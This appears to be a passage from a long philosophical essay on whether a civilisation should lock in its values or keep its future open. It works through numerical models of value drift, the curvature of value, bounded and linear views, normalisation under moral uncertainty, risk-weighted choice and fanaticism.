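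An example shows why this might be tempting. Suppose one party cares only about schools and its rival only about the army. Tax revenue is 100 in each of two terms, loans carry no interest, and the value of spending grows with its square root. A governing party that is sure of re-election spends 100 in each term. If it has a 50% chance of losing, it does best to borrow 60 and spend 160 now, leaving 40 for the next term. If its chance of losing is only 10%, it borrows about 10.5. Borrowing 60 helps the governing party but lowers the combined value of spending over the two terms from 20 to about 19.

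Real governments borrow more than standard theory recommends. According to *The Political Economy of Government Debt* (Alesina and Passalacqua, 2015), debt should rise in wars and recessions and otherwise stay roughly constant relative to national income. Yet American debt rose in the peacetime 1980s, and 11 of 20 rich countries ran deficits in at least 80% of the years from 1960 to 2011. These figures fit the theory that politicians borrow to constrain their successors, but they also fit other explanations. For example, many governments may have kept spending too much because they failed to notice in the early 1970s that growth was slowing.

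Debt also differs from value lock-in because it limits what later governments can afford but doesn't change what they want, and they can eventually repay it. A referendum on leaving a political union is closer to lock-in, since the result may be very hard to reverse. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to stay or leave permanently. In each period, staying is worth 0.5 to everyone, while leaving is worth 1 to some voters and 0 to the rest. The share of voters who would gain from leaving changes from one period to the next. If that share averages 40%, never leaving is best as long as people weight the next period at least 83% as much as the current one.

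Even so, the electorate may leave quickly. A voter who expects the others to choose leaving soon will think that staying now makes little difference to the future, so she votes for her short-term interest. This can happen even when those who would gain from leaving in the short term agree that never leaving would be best. Requiring a large enough supermajority prevents it. Moldovanu and Rosar compare this with work by Tabellini and Alesina in which today's median voter is too eager to take irreversible steps because she expects someone with different preferences to replace her.

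They also report Hans Gersbach's finding that the option to wait can have negative value for a group that decides by simple majority. This cannot happen to one person with stable values if the delay itself does no harm.

### What the generational model leaves out

The thesis summary acknowledges that its social planner treats all preferences as equally valid, so later preferences cannot be objectively better. This matters for lock-in because some drift may be correction. If half of each generation's drift is an improvement that the first generation ought to welcome, only the other half should count as a loss, and β falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The preferred delay then rises from 8 generations to 32, and a generation will tolerate a delay of up to 64. With 34 generations left, every generation before the last would pass the choice on. A first generation that mistakes moral progress for decay will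 therefore lock in its values when it should have waited.

The model also assumes that nobody can influence drift. But parents and schools try to pass on their values, and a generation that slowed drift would have less reason to act early.

The model also assumes that preferences and beliefs don't affect each other, although people often believe what suits them. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies irreversible environmental decisions in which decision-makers can observe the accumulated damage but hold biased beliefs. If successors ignore inconvenient evidence, leaving the decision to them is worth less than the formula implies.

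Earlier generations in the model also cannot constrain later ones, except by making the decision themselves. Constitutions are a counterexample to this assumption. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long 2019) finds that the writer of a constitution should set an upper and a lower limit on policy and let later politicians choose a policy within those limits. In the 34-generation example, the first generation would not need to decide at once if it could enforce even one rule about the date of the decision.

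Finally, somebody has to make the irreversible decision before the game ends. That requirement is reasonable for a climate investment with a deadline, but a civilisation might never have to lock in its values. If the last generation could also decline, the first would have to compare its own lock-in with a future that stays open, as in the earlier model of drift and correction.

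## How does the curvature of value change the verdict?

In the model of drift and correction, a year under near-optimal values adds a full year of value and any other year adds nothing. Many of the futures people hope for or fear fall in between. A decent civilisation might never leave the solar system, or rival creeds, only one of them right, might divide the galaxy. The value of such a future depends on curvature, and whether curvature favours lock-in depends on whether that future is likely to come from locking in values early or from leaving the future open.

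Let x be the share of all attainable resources that a civilisation uses well. A simple family of curves gives a future the value

u(x) = x^a,

with a between 0 and 1. If a is 1, value is proportional to x, and if a is 0.5, it grows with the square root of x. As a approaches 0, using almost any amount well becomes nearly as good as using everything well.

The curve has to apply to a physical quantity such as x, because value measured by choices between gambles already includes curvature. If a person's choices give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, that figure already reflects how much she cares about the extra resources, so taking its square root would count the same attitude twice.

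Curvature makes no difference if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, because u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 for every a. The threshold p > q from the one-shot model, where failure is worth nothing, therefore holds for both linear and very concave views.

### When lock-in is the safe option

Suppose that a civilisation can lock in something modest, such as a constitution that guarantees good lives for everyone in the solar system but forbids expansion beyond it. This secures x = s for certain. The open future reaches x = 1 with probability g and x = 0 otherwise. Locking in is better when s^a is greater than g. Taking logarithms gives a·ln s > ln g, and dividing by ln s, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

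a < ln g / ln s.

With g at 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Share secured (s) | Lock-in wins if a is below | Its value at a = 1 | Its value at a = 0.5 | Its value at a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 10^−10 | 0.05 | 10^−10 | 0.00001 | 0.32 |

The last row is more realistic than it looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies humanity could ever affect at 20 billion, so a perfect society spread across the whole Milky Way would have an s of 5 × 10^−11. To prefer that society to a 30% chance of a perfect society across all 20 billion galaxies, a person must think that 20 billion times the resources would make a future at most 3.3 times as good.

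She can estimate her own a by considering gambles. Suppose she can have common-sense utopia for certain, or a 10% chance of a version 20 times as large, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view the gamble is worth twice as much. If she refuses it, 20^a must be less than 10, so her a is below 0.77. That bound isn't low enough to favour lock-in in any row of the table. To favour lock-in in the first row, she would also have to refuse a 30% chance of ten times as much. In the last row, she would have to refuse a 30% chance of ten billion times as much, though plenty of people would.

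But their refusal might have other causes. They may care especially about the people alive today, who would die if the gamble failed. They may also dislike risk itself, which is different from curvature. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* describes someone who gets the same utility from every unit of a good but still prefers 30 units for certain to an even chance of 100 or none.

The power curve also has no upper limit, because each doubling of resources multiplies value by the same factor for ever. A curve that levels off is

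u(x) = (1 + h)x / (x + h).

The value at x = 1 is still 1, but no amount of resources could raise it above 1 + h, and it reaches half of that limit at x = h. If s is less than g, locking in is better when

h < s(1 − g) / (g − s).

For the three shares in the table, h must be below 0.35, 0.024 and 2.3 × 10^−10. When s is very small, the modest future must already have about 30% of the maximum possible value. Someone who would lock in a single-galaxy civilisation on this basis must therefore think that value starts to level off at roughly the scale of a galaxy.

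Both curves are based on assumptions that favor lock-in, namely that it cannot fail and that a failed open future is worth nothing. If locking in has a 90% chance of securing its tenth of the resources, the first threshold falls from 0.52 to 0.48. If its chance is no better than g, no amount of curvature makes lock-in the better choice. If failed open futures still use a hundredth of the resources well, the first threshold falls from 0.52 to 0.37. If an open future would at worst match the modest constitution, there is no case for locking in that constitution.

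### When lock-in is the gamble

Lock-in might instead hand everything to a single value system. With probability p that system is right and x is 1, and otherwise x is 0, so locking in is worth p whatever a is. In the open future, values keep changing, and the civilisation has near-optimal ones for the long-run share π* of the time. If it uses its resources evenly over a very long history, x will almost certainly be close to π*. Lock-in is then better only when

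p > (π*)^a.

In the drift-heavy case, setting a = 0.5 raises the threshold from π* = 1/3 to 0.58, so a civilisation with a p of 0.4 should keep its future open instead of locking in. Even slight curvature is enough, since the verdict changes at any a below 0.83. If curvature was the reason the person refused a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large, her a is below 0.83. In the learning-heavy case, setting a = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.89, and the verdict stays the same.

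A horizon of 1,000 years is long enough. At the drift-heavy rates, the share of time under good values over that period typically falls within about 12 percentage points of one third, and the open future is worth about 0.57 on average.

A more important assumption is that the curve applies to the total over all of history. If each year has its own curve and the values of the years add up, curvature changes nothing, because x is either 0 or 1 in any single year, and the threshold returns to one third. So curvature counts against lock-in here only if a good century is worth less when many good centuries came before it. That is plausible if what matters is discovery or great art, which people might exhaust, but much less plausible if what matters is happiness, since the happiness of people long ago doesn't make anyone's happiness today less valuable.

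Good values can also have a share of space instead of a share of time. Suppose the five factions from the one-shot model each get a fifth of all resources, and exactly one of them is right. Then x is 0.2 for certain. On a linear view, an outsider who gives each faction a 20% chance of being right is indifferent between dividing the resources and giving everything to one faction at random. With any curvature, she prefers to divide. A faction that gives itself a 40% chance of being right would want everything on a linear view, but with a = 0.5 it should accept a fifth, because division is worth 0.45 to it and taking everything is worth 0.4. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* assumes that the correct moral system is linear, and says that diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

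Trade could make the plural future better than these shares suggest. In an example from Forethought, most people would be almost fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both groups would get nearly the best future they could imagine. Groups might also agree on a use of resources that serves them both. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom could create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

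In the galaxy example, the utilitarians have a linear view, and they do well because their neighbours' view isn't linear. Two groups with linear views have much less to offer each other, because each wants all the resources for its own particular purpose. Forethought compares them to believers in two different gods, who agree that worship is what matters but can't worship both gods at once. Either believer would find it easier to strike a deal with an environmentalist. Someone deciding whether to risk everything on a lock-in should therefore ask how quickly other people's values level off, as well as her own.

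Both cases are instances of one formula. Suppose locking in has probability p of using a share y of resources well, the open future has probability g of using a share z well, and failure is worth nothing. Lock-in is better when

p·y^a > g·z^a.

At a = 1, this compares the average amounts. As a falls towards 0, the amounts drop out and only the probabilities matter. Curvature therefore favours whichever option is more likely to achieve something. That option is lock-in if lock-in means a modest constitution, but openness if lock-in means a single creed ruling everything. We can't infer whether a civilisation should wait from the concavity of value without knowing which option is safer.

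### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few plausible moral views are concave in the way these examples require. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. They then consider the futures that could occur if humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. A view is fussy if it counts only a tiny share of these futures as mostly-great, perhaps less than 1% by probability. The larger that share, the more easygoing the view.

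Linear views are fussy about both quantity and quality. A civilisation that leaves most of the reachable galaxies unused can't get half of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others. They report a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds unlike ours might be capable of much better experiences. If most ways of using a galaxy achieve less than half as much as the best way, a universe full of free and happy people could still fall well short of mostly-great.

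A survey about intensity is weak evidence about value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill rely more on the vast number of things future beings could do with matter and energy. On a view where value levels off early, a civilisation can make up for poor quality with quantity. If h is 0.01 and a civilisation uses all available resources, but only a tenth as well as it could, x is 0.1 and the future is worth 0.92, compared with 0.1 on a linear view.

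They set aside two other kinds of view. If value grows faster than resources, so that a is above 1, it can be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. If value grows more slowly than resources but without limit, as on the power curves above, a tiny chance of a large enough future can still outweigh any guaranteed outcome. With a = 0.5, a one-in-a-million chance of more than a trillion times the resources is better than having the original amount for sure. Someone who wants to avoid such results has to put an upper limit on value and say what the limit applies to.

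### A limit on the value of the whole universe

The limit most naturally applies to the universe as a whole. But if the universe is very large, it probably contains many other civilisations, and humanity can add only a little to what they have already achieved. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch, so the value humanity adds would be roughly proportional to the size of its contribution.

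To see how quickly this happens, suppose that other civilisations use an amount B of resources well, measured in units of everything humanity could ever use. Humanity's contribution is then worth u(B + x) − u(B), which we can rescale so that x = 1 is still worth 1. With a = 0.5, this gives:

| Resources others use well (B) | Value of a safe lock-in with s = 0.1 | Threshold for a lock-in that gambles, drift-heavy case |
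|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

If there is even one other civilisation as large as humanity could ever become, both verdicts reverse. The safe lock-in is then worth less than the open future's 0.3, and the gamble is worth taking at p = 0.4.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results about theories on which the value of a world isn't the sum of each individual's contribution, such as average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing. Suppose N people whom we can't affect have an average wellbeing of m, and we add n people with an average of w. The overall average changes by n(w − m)/(N + n). If N is much larger than n, this is nearly n(w − m)/N, so each new person contributes separately, in proportion to how far her wellbeing exceeds m. Average utilitarianism then favours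 creating as many people above that level as possible. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for results like this to matter in practice.

This argument is weaker if we aren't sure that anyone else is out there. On a concave view of the whole universe, what humanity does matters far more if it is alone. With the square-root curve, using everything well adds 1 to the value of an otherwise empty universe but only about 0.05 if B is 100. The possibility that the universe is otherwise empty therefore strongly affects the decision, even if it is unlikely. Suppose a person gives a 90% chance to B being 100 and a 10% chance to there being nobody else. Her threshold in the drift-heavy case is 0.50, so at p = 0.4 she should still keep the future open. Locking in would become the better choice only if she were more than about 98% sure that the other civilisations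 exist, or 99.8% sure if B were 10,000.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that there are vast numbers of other civilisations, because on leading theories the whole universe is far larger than the part we can observe. Cosmology might justify 98% confidence in that size, but it is harder to be that sure that other civilisations exist and use their resources well, since nobody has ever detected one. A limit on the value of the whole universe therefore doesn't guarantee that value is linear for practical purposes.

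### A limit on humanity's contribution

The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. That limit matters only if it is low enough for humanity to get near it. If h is 100, half of all attainable resources are worth 0.502, so the view is practically linear.

The main objection to such views is that they can favor an option that is plainly worse for the universe. Suppose aliens will produce either 0 or 8 units of good, with equal chances. Humanity can either add 4 units in both cases, or add 12 if the aliens produce nothing and 0 if they produce 8. The first plan leaves the universe with 4 or 12 units and the second with 8 or 12, again with equal chances, so the second is better by any impartial standard. But if value is the square root of humanity's contribution, the first plan has an expected value of 2 and the second only about 1.7. Preferring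 the first plan violates what philosophers call stochastic dominance.

A person could reply that she isn't impartial. She may care about humanity's future as a parent cares about her own children, without ranking universes at all. This attitude is coherent, and many people probably share it. But it would be an odd basis for a theory of which futures are best, and an alien with the same attitude toward its own species would have no reason to share her preferences.

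Views of this kind also have to combine good things with bad ones. Let v be a curve that rises towards 1 as goods increase and falls below zero for bads. With g now standing for the amount of good and b for the amount of bad, a view can count them separately or jointly:

separate: v(g) + v(−b)

joint: v(g − b)

Suppose v(y) = y / (1 + |y|), which treats goods and bads symmetrically, and one option yields 10 units of good and 1 of bad while another yields 5 units of good and no bad. If we apply v to the good and the bad separately and add the results, the first option is worth 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and the second 0.83, so the second is better. If we instead apply v to the net amount, the first option is worth v(9) = 0.90 and the second is still worth 0.83, so the first is better.

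Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count goods and bads separately, but then a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly lower a future's value, so a view that seemed easy to satisfy becomes very hard to satisfy. There are about 10^22 stars in the affectable universe. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star is already halfway to the upper limit of 1, and that a civilisation fills every star system with good things except one, which it fills with equally intense suffering. The goods are worth almost 1, but the one bad system takes away 0.5. If the world's wealth today is $400 trillion, one part in 10^22 of it is about four millionths of a cent.

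This can reverse the earlier conclusion that curvature favours a plural future. Suppose 1,000 independent groups divide the stars, and each has a 1% chance of creating one star system's worth of suffering. With the same v, that future is worth only about 0.1 on average, even if the goods reach their limit. A lock-in with p = 0.4 is better, at 0.4, if a mistake only wastes the resources. If a mistake fills the universe with suffering, the lock-in is worth −0.2 and the plural future is better.

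Joint counting is far less strict, but it has an odd feature that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, for a total value of 0, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would raise the total to 0.5. It is hard to believe that one happy solar system could make so much difference to such a universe.

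One jointly counting view avoids this. Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying people's average wellbeing by a concave function of the number of people. One more happy solar system would barely change either, so it would barely change the value. But this view must still either apply only to humanity's contribution, which brings the problems described above, or become almost linear against a large enough background.

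### Are linear views fanatical?

The only clearly easygoing views left are those that set a low limit on humanity's contribution and count goods and bads jointly. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe them as a small fraction of the possible views. But these views may still deserve a large share of a person's credence, and the other views also have serious problems.

The usual complaint against linear views is that they are fanatical. If a guaranteed common-sense utopia uses one star out of 10^22, a linear view makes a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, almost 10^17 times as valuable as that utopia. Anyone who thinks the gamble is worse must reject the linear view, and if they use a power curve, its exponent a must be below about 0.23.

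A defender of linear views has two replies. First, people are bad at grasping large numbers. Surveys about charitable giving find that they will pay little more to achieve much more, and if that is a mistake, the appeal of common-sense utopia may come from the same mistake. Second, as Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves argue, a gamble can be more valuable and still be wrong to take, for instance because nobody should run huge risks on behalf of everyone else, though they concede that there is something wrong even with ranking the gamble so highly.

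The second reply's rule against gambling with everybody's future would also forbid imposing one value system at p = 0.4, however well that option scored. The rule might even permit a modest lock-in that is nearly worthless on a linear view. Someone with linear values who follows the rule may therefore choose much as if her values were concave.

Even people with linear values can face diminishing returns to resources. MacAskill suggests that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, might try to create an infinite amount of it. They would pursue the most promising methods first, so each additional galaxy would add less to their chance of success. He notes that their view would still be fussy, because they would want resources for a very unusual purpose. But its curvature would still matter when comparing a guaranteed share of resources with a chance of getting all of them.

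None of this makes the easygoing view safe again, but the curvature of value remains an open question. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that value is nearly linear in practice, the threshold for a lock-in that is a gamble returns to π*, and a modest lock-in is attractive only if the open future is almost hopeless.

### A small chance of dystopia

One of the views behind the one-shot thresholds sets an upper limit on value but no lower limit. A lower limit seems hard to defend. In a world already near that limit, if goods and bads were counted separately, a little more happiness could justify adding any amount of suffering. If they were counted jointly, it could be worth accepting an even chance of vastly more suffering for an even chance of cancelling the existing suffering.

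Without a lower limit, dystopia can dominate the comparison. Let D be how far below extinction a dystopia is, and let the chance of it be d₁ if the civilisation locks in and d₂ if it stays open. Let G₁ and G₂ be the average value that each option gets from all its other outcomes. Locking in is better when

G₁ − G₂ > D·(d₁ − d₂).

The left-hand side lies between −1 and 1 if the other outcomes are no worse than extinction. With D at 10,000, as in the one-shot examples, a difference of more than 1 in 10,000 between the two chances of dystopia therefore outweighs everything else. Often a much smaller difference is enough. In the drift-heavy case with a = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the open future is ahead by 0.18, and an extra 1-in-56,000 chance of dystopia would cancel that lead. In the first row of the safe lock-in table, lock-in is ahead by only 0.016 at a = 0.5, and an extra 1-in-600,000 chance would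 cancel it.

A linear view that weighs goods and bads equally puts the worst feasible future at about −1. In the drift-heavy case, locking in at p = 0.4 is then ahead by 0.067, so it would take an extra 6.7% chance of dystopia to change the verdict. The bounded view differs because it limits how much good counts. It treats the best feasible future as not much better than a happy solar system, so a universe full of suffering is far worse than the best future is good. If suffering around one star is about as bad as a common-sense utopia there is good, suffering around 10^22 stars would make D far larger than 10,000.

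Nobody can estimate differences of one in 600,000 between two long-run futures. A person with such a view would in practice have to choose whichever option seems less likely to end in dystopia, and curvature over good outcomes would hardly matter. She might even prefer extinction to both options, since at D = 10,000 any future with a chance of dystopia above one in 10,000 has negative expected value. Limiting only the value of good outcomes therefore removes fanaticism about small chances of paradise but leaves a similar fanaticism about small chances of dystopia.

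Locking in values early and leaving the future open could both lead to great harm. A cruel dictator could make his cruelty permanent. In a plural future, groups can threaten one another. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can demand some of his resources by threatening to mistreat animals on a vast scale. Suppose that people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest well. On a scale where using all resources well is worth 1, this future is worth 0.98 if bads weigh the same as goods, but −0.01 if bads weigh 100 times as much.

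MacAskill considers how good trade could make a plural future under different views of value, if at least one person in a million aims at what is really good. The middle column below assumes that people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| Type of view | Mostly-great future, with some threats carried out | Mostly-great future, with threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
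| Upper limit, joint counting, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, joint counting, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, separate counting | Unlikely, and probably no better than extinction | Likely |
| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other groups want compatible things | Unlikely unless other groups want compatible things |
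| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other groups want compatible things |

On most views that put an upper limit on value, the case for a plural future depends on whether its members can stop one another from carrying out threats. A single power that locked in its values would have no rivals to threaten it, but its own values could be the source of the suffering. MacAskill thinks preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, but he isn't sure that the different groups would agree on a legal system that could reliably do it, or that such a system would last.

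## What if one is unsure which value function is correct?

Someone who finds the arguments about curvature inconclusive still has to decide whether to lock in. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this problem with a person who gives equal credence to the three utilitarian views behind the one-shot thresholds. One is the linear view. We call the second "fully bounded" because it limits both how good and how bad things can get, and the third "half-bounded" because it limits only how good they can get. On the scale used so far, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on the half-bounded view and −1 on the others.

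She has two options:

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

One can read the safety-focused option as locking in decent but modest values early, and the upside-focused option as leaving the future open. This is only an interpretation, since Moorhouse and MacAskill don't describe either option as a lock-in. Someone who thinks of lock-in as imposing a single creed on the universe might read the options the other way round.

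Counting eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the options are worth:

| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Fully bounded | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Half-bounded | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Averaging each column gives 0.53 for the safety-focused option and −333 for the upside-focused one. Almost all of that gap comes from a single cell of the table. The upside-focused option would have the higher average only if its chance of dystopia fell from 10% to less than about 1 in 20,000, with the chance of extinction rising by the same amount.

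### Why the average needs a common scale

A person's choices between gambles determine her value function only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 Fahrenheit. Multiplying every number on the linear view by 10,000 doesn't change how that view ranks gambles, but it does change the average across the three views. The three views don't determine which multiplier to use, yet the upside-focused option has the highest average once the multiplier exceeds about 1,800.

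Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give an example of how hard it is to compare value across theories. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Average utilitarians think it would be wrong to adopt the policy, and total utilitarians think it would be wrong not to. It is very unclear how to tell which wrong would be greater, and several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are never, or almost never, possible.

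If they are possible, a person has to decide what the views agree on. Moorhouse and MacAskill go through several proposals and report the results for the first, fourth and fifth rows below. The results for the other two rows follow from their figures.

| What all three views agree on | Better option |
|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best feasible future | Safety-focused, by a very wide margin |
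| The gap between the worst and best feasible futures | Upside-focused |
| The gap between the worst feasible future and extinction | Upside-focused |
| The spread of values over a fixed range of outcomes | Safety-focused, narrowly |
| Whatever each pair of views seems to have in common | Upside-focused, by a wide margin |

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three proposals because they make the weight of a moral view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than previously thought. On the linear view, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future must still count as 1, saving a given number of lives counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. On a bounded view, the value of saving those lives hardly changes. Someone who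 used one of these methods would therefore have had to start ignoring the linear view in everyday decisions because of this discovery, which seems absurd.

The fourth proposal, variance normalisation, rescales each view so that its values have the same variance over some prior distribution of outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors argue that this is the most plausible way to give every theory an "equal say". Which option it favours here depends on the prior. If eutopia, common-sense utopia, extinction and dystopia are equally likely, it favours the upside-focused option. If dystopia has a 1% chance and the other three are equally likely, it favours the safety-focused option. This is because the half-bounded view has a smaller variance when dystopia is rare, so rescaling shrinks the very negative value it assigns to dystopia by less.

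The prior also has to cover more than the options at hand. Suppose a person rescales her theories for each decision, and has equal credence in three theories that rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. When she compares only two options, every theory has the same spread, so she chooses the option that two of the three theories prefer: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prove that any statistical method applied separately to each decision can lead to such a cycle. Using one scale for all decisions avoids the cycle, but according to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any method that respects unanimous preferences and is independent of irrelevant alternatives makes one theory a dictator.

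The pairwise proposal scales the views using what each pair has in common. On both the linear and half-bounded views, bads add up without limit, so it is natural to suppose that the worst feasible future is equally bad on both. To give it a value of −10,000 on each, we multiply the linear view's values by 10,000. The half-bounded and fully bounded views have the same upper limit, so the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is plausibly the same on both, and neither needs rescaling. The average values are then about 167 for the safety-focused option and 1,667 for the upside-focused one.

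This rescaling also has the attraction of putting common-sense utopia at 1 on the linear view, close to the 0.8 it has on the bounded ones, so the views assign roughly the same value to one happy solar system and differ only over larger things. Moorhouse and MacAskill cautiously favour variance normalisation and pairwise comparison over the other methods. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on either bounded view, so the linear view should have more influence over choices between futures that are better than extinction. They mention a possible objection to this. Before learning anything about the world, someone with an unbounded view would want most of her influence to be in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in this one, so she might be entitled to very little influence here.

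### How much credence in a bounded view is enough?

Take the modest lock-in again, with simpler numbers. It guarantees a future worth 0.8 on a bounded view and almost nothing on a linear one. The open future has a 30% chance of being the best feasible future and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 0.3 on both views. If b is the person's credence in the bounded view and she puts both views on an equal scale, lock-in is better when

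0.8b > 0.3,

so b must exceed 0.375. Now let the linear view's stakes count w times as much. Lock-in gains 0.5 if the bounded view is right and loses 0.3w if the linear view is right. It is therefore better when 0.5b > 0.3w(1 − b), which gives

b > 0.3w / (0.5 + 0.3w).

| Weight of the linear view's stakes (w) | Credence in the bounded view must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 86% |
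| 10,000 | 99.98% |

The last row uses the weight that the pairwise comparison implies. Few people could be that confident about any question in moral philosophy, so on that scale a modest lock-in is nearly always a mistake. The relevant credence in bounded views is also lower than it may seem, because it excludes those that behave like linear views in a large universe.

Giving the linear view more weight can favour lock-in. Suppose lock-in imposes a single value system at p = 0.4 in the drift-heavy case, and the person divides her credence between a linear view and the square-root view, applied to the total over all of history. The linear view favours lock-in by 0.07, and the square-root view favours the open future by 0.18. If the two views' stakes count equally, she should lock in only if her credence in the square-root view is below 27%. If the linear view's stakes count ten times as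 much, she should lock in if that credence is below 79%.

### Curved value or caution about risk?

A person may prefer the safe option even though she is sure that value is linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates this with two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but cares a great deal about a guaranteed minimum. Both would take one cup over a coin toss between two cups and none. Expected utility theory has to describe both by saying that the second cup adds less value than the first, which is false of the drinker who enjoys every cup equally.

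The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility separates the two attitudes. It starts with the value of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals that chance, the theory agrees with expected utility. A cautious person gives small chances less weight than that. For example, if she squares the chance, a gamble that yields 1 with chance g and 0 otherwise is worth g². A 30% chance of the best feasible future is then worth 0.09, less than a future certain to be worth 0.1. She should therefore lock in the modest future, even though on a linear view its expected value is only a third of the gamble's.

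With these outcomes, squaring the chance gives the same choices as taking the square root of value, because s exceeds g² whenever the square root of s exceeds g. This also holds when lock-in is the gamble. In the drift-heavy case, a long open future reliably spends a third of its time under good values, so someone with linear values who squares chances should lock in only if p² is above one third. The threshold for p is then 0.58, the same as with square-root value.

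The two attitudes have different effects when there is value elsewhere in the universe. Curvature over the whole universe matters less as the amount elsewhere grows. Under the squared rule, she still prefers the certain 0.1 if she knows that amount, because it adds the same to both options. Her caution under this rule fades only if she is unsure how much there is. Suppose she thinks that any amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely, where 1 is the most that humanity could add. The safe option then adds 0.1 to her valuation of the universe, and the gamble adds about 0.30. The risk that humanity adds is small next to the one she already faces, so she treats it much as an expected-value maximiser would.

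The main argument for rules like Buchak's is that many sensible people have preferences that no value function can reproduce under expected utility theory. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If getting nothing has value 0, the first preference implies that 10% of the value of $5 million is more than 11% of the value of $1 million, and the second implies the opposite. Under the squared rule, someone for whom $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million has both preferences. Defenders of expected utility reply that the description of the gamble leaves something out, such as the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. The Stanford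 Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if we can always redescribe the outcomes in this way, the theory may stop ruling anything out.

The most widely discussed objection to rules like Buchak's is that they can make a person inconsistent over time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will soon discover a sure way to the best feasible future, which is worth 1. If they don't, they can either lock in a future worth 0.1 or keep their future open, with a 30% chance of reaching the best one. Consider a person who squares chances and makes her plan before knowing whether the discovery will happen. If she plans to keep the future open, her total chance of 1 is 65%, which she values at 0.42. If she plans to lock in, she is sure of at least 0.1 and has a 50% chance of gaining another 0.9, which she values at 0.325 in total. She therefore plans to keep the future open. But if the discovery doesn't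 happen, she values keeping the future open at 0.09 and locking in at 0.1, so she locks in after all.

If she foresees this, she will want to rule out lock-in before she hears about the discovery, and will turn down free information that might lead her to change her mind. So the usual guarantee that a person with stable values can't lose by waiting to learn more doesn't hold for her. She could stick to her original plan, or accept that her evaluation of a choice may properly change once some possibilities are gone. Neither response is absurd, but both are awkward for a decision that may stay open for centuries, because the people who would have to stick to the plan have not been born yet.

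### When the highest stakes take over

Maximising expected choiceworthiness means choosing the option with the highest average value across moral theories, weighted by one's credence in each. This treats uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. Critics object that it is fanatical, because a theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine the choice even if one has very little credence in it.

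Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the right room. The left room has four residents, who have a 50% chance of being at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a theory of strict duties, under which the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the average scores are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the left room scores higher under the theory in which it has 99% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that, for any set of theories and options, adding a theory with high enough stakes will decide the ranking, however small the credence in that theory.

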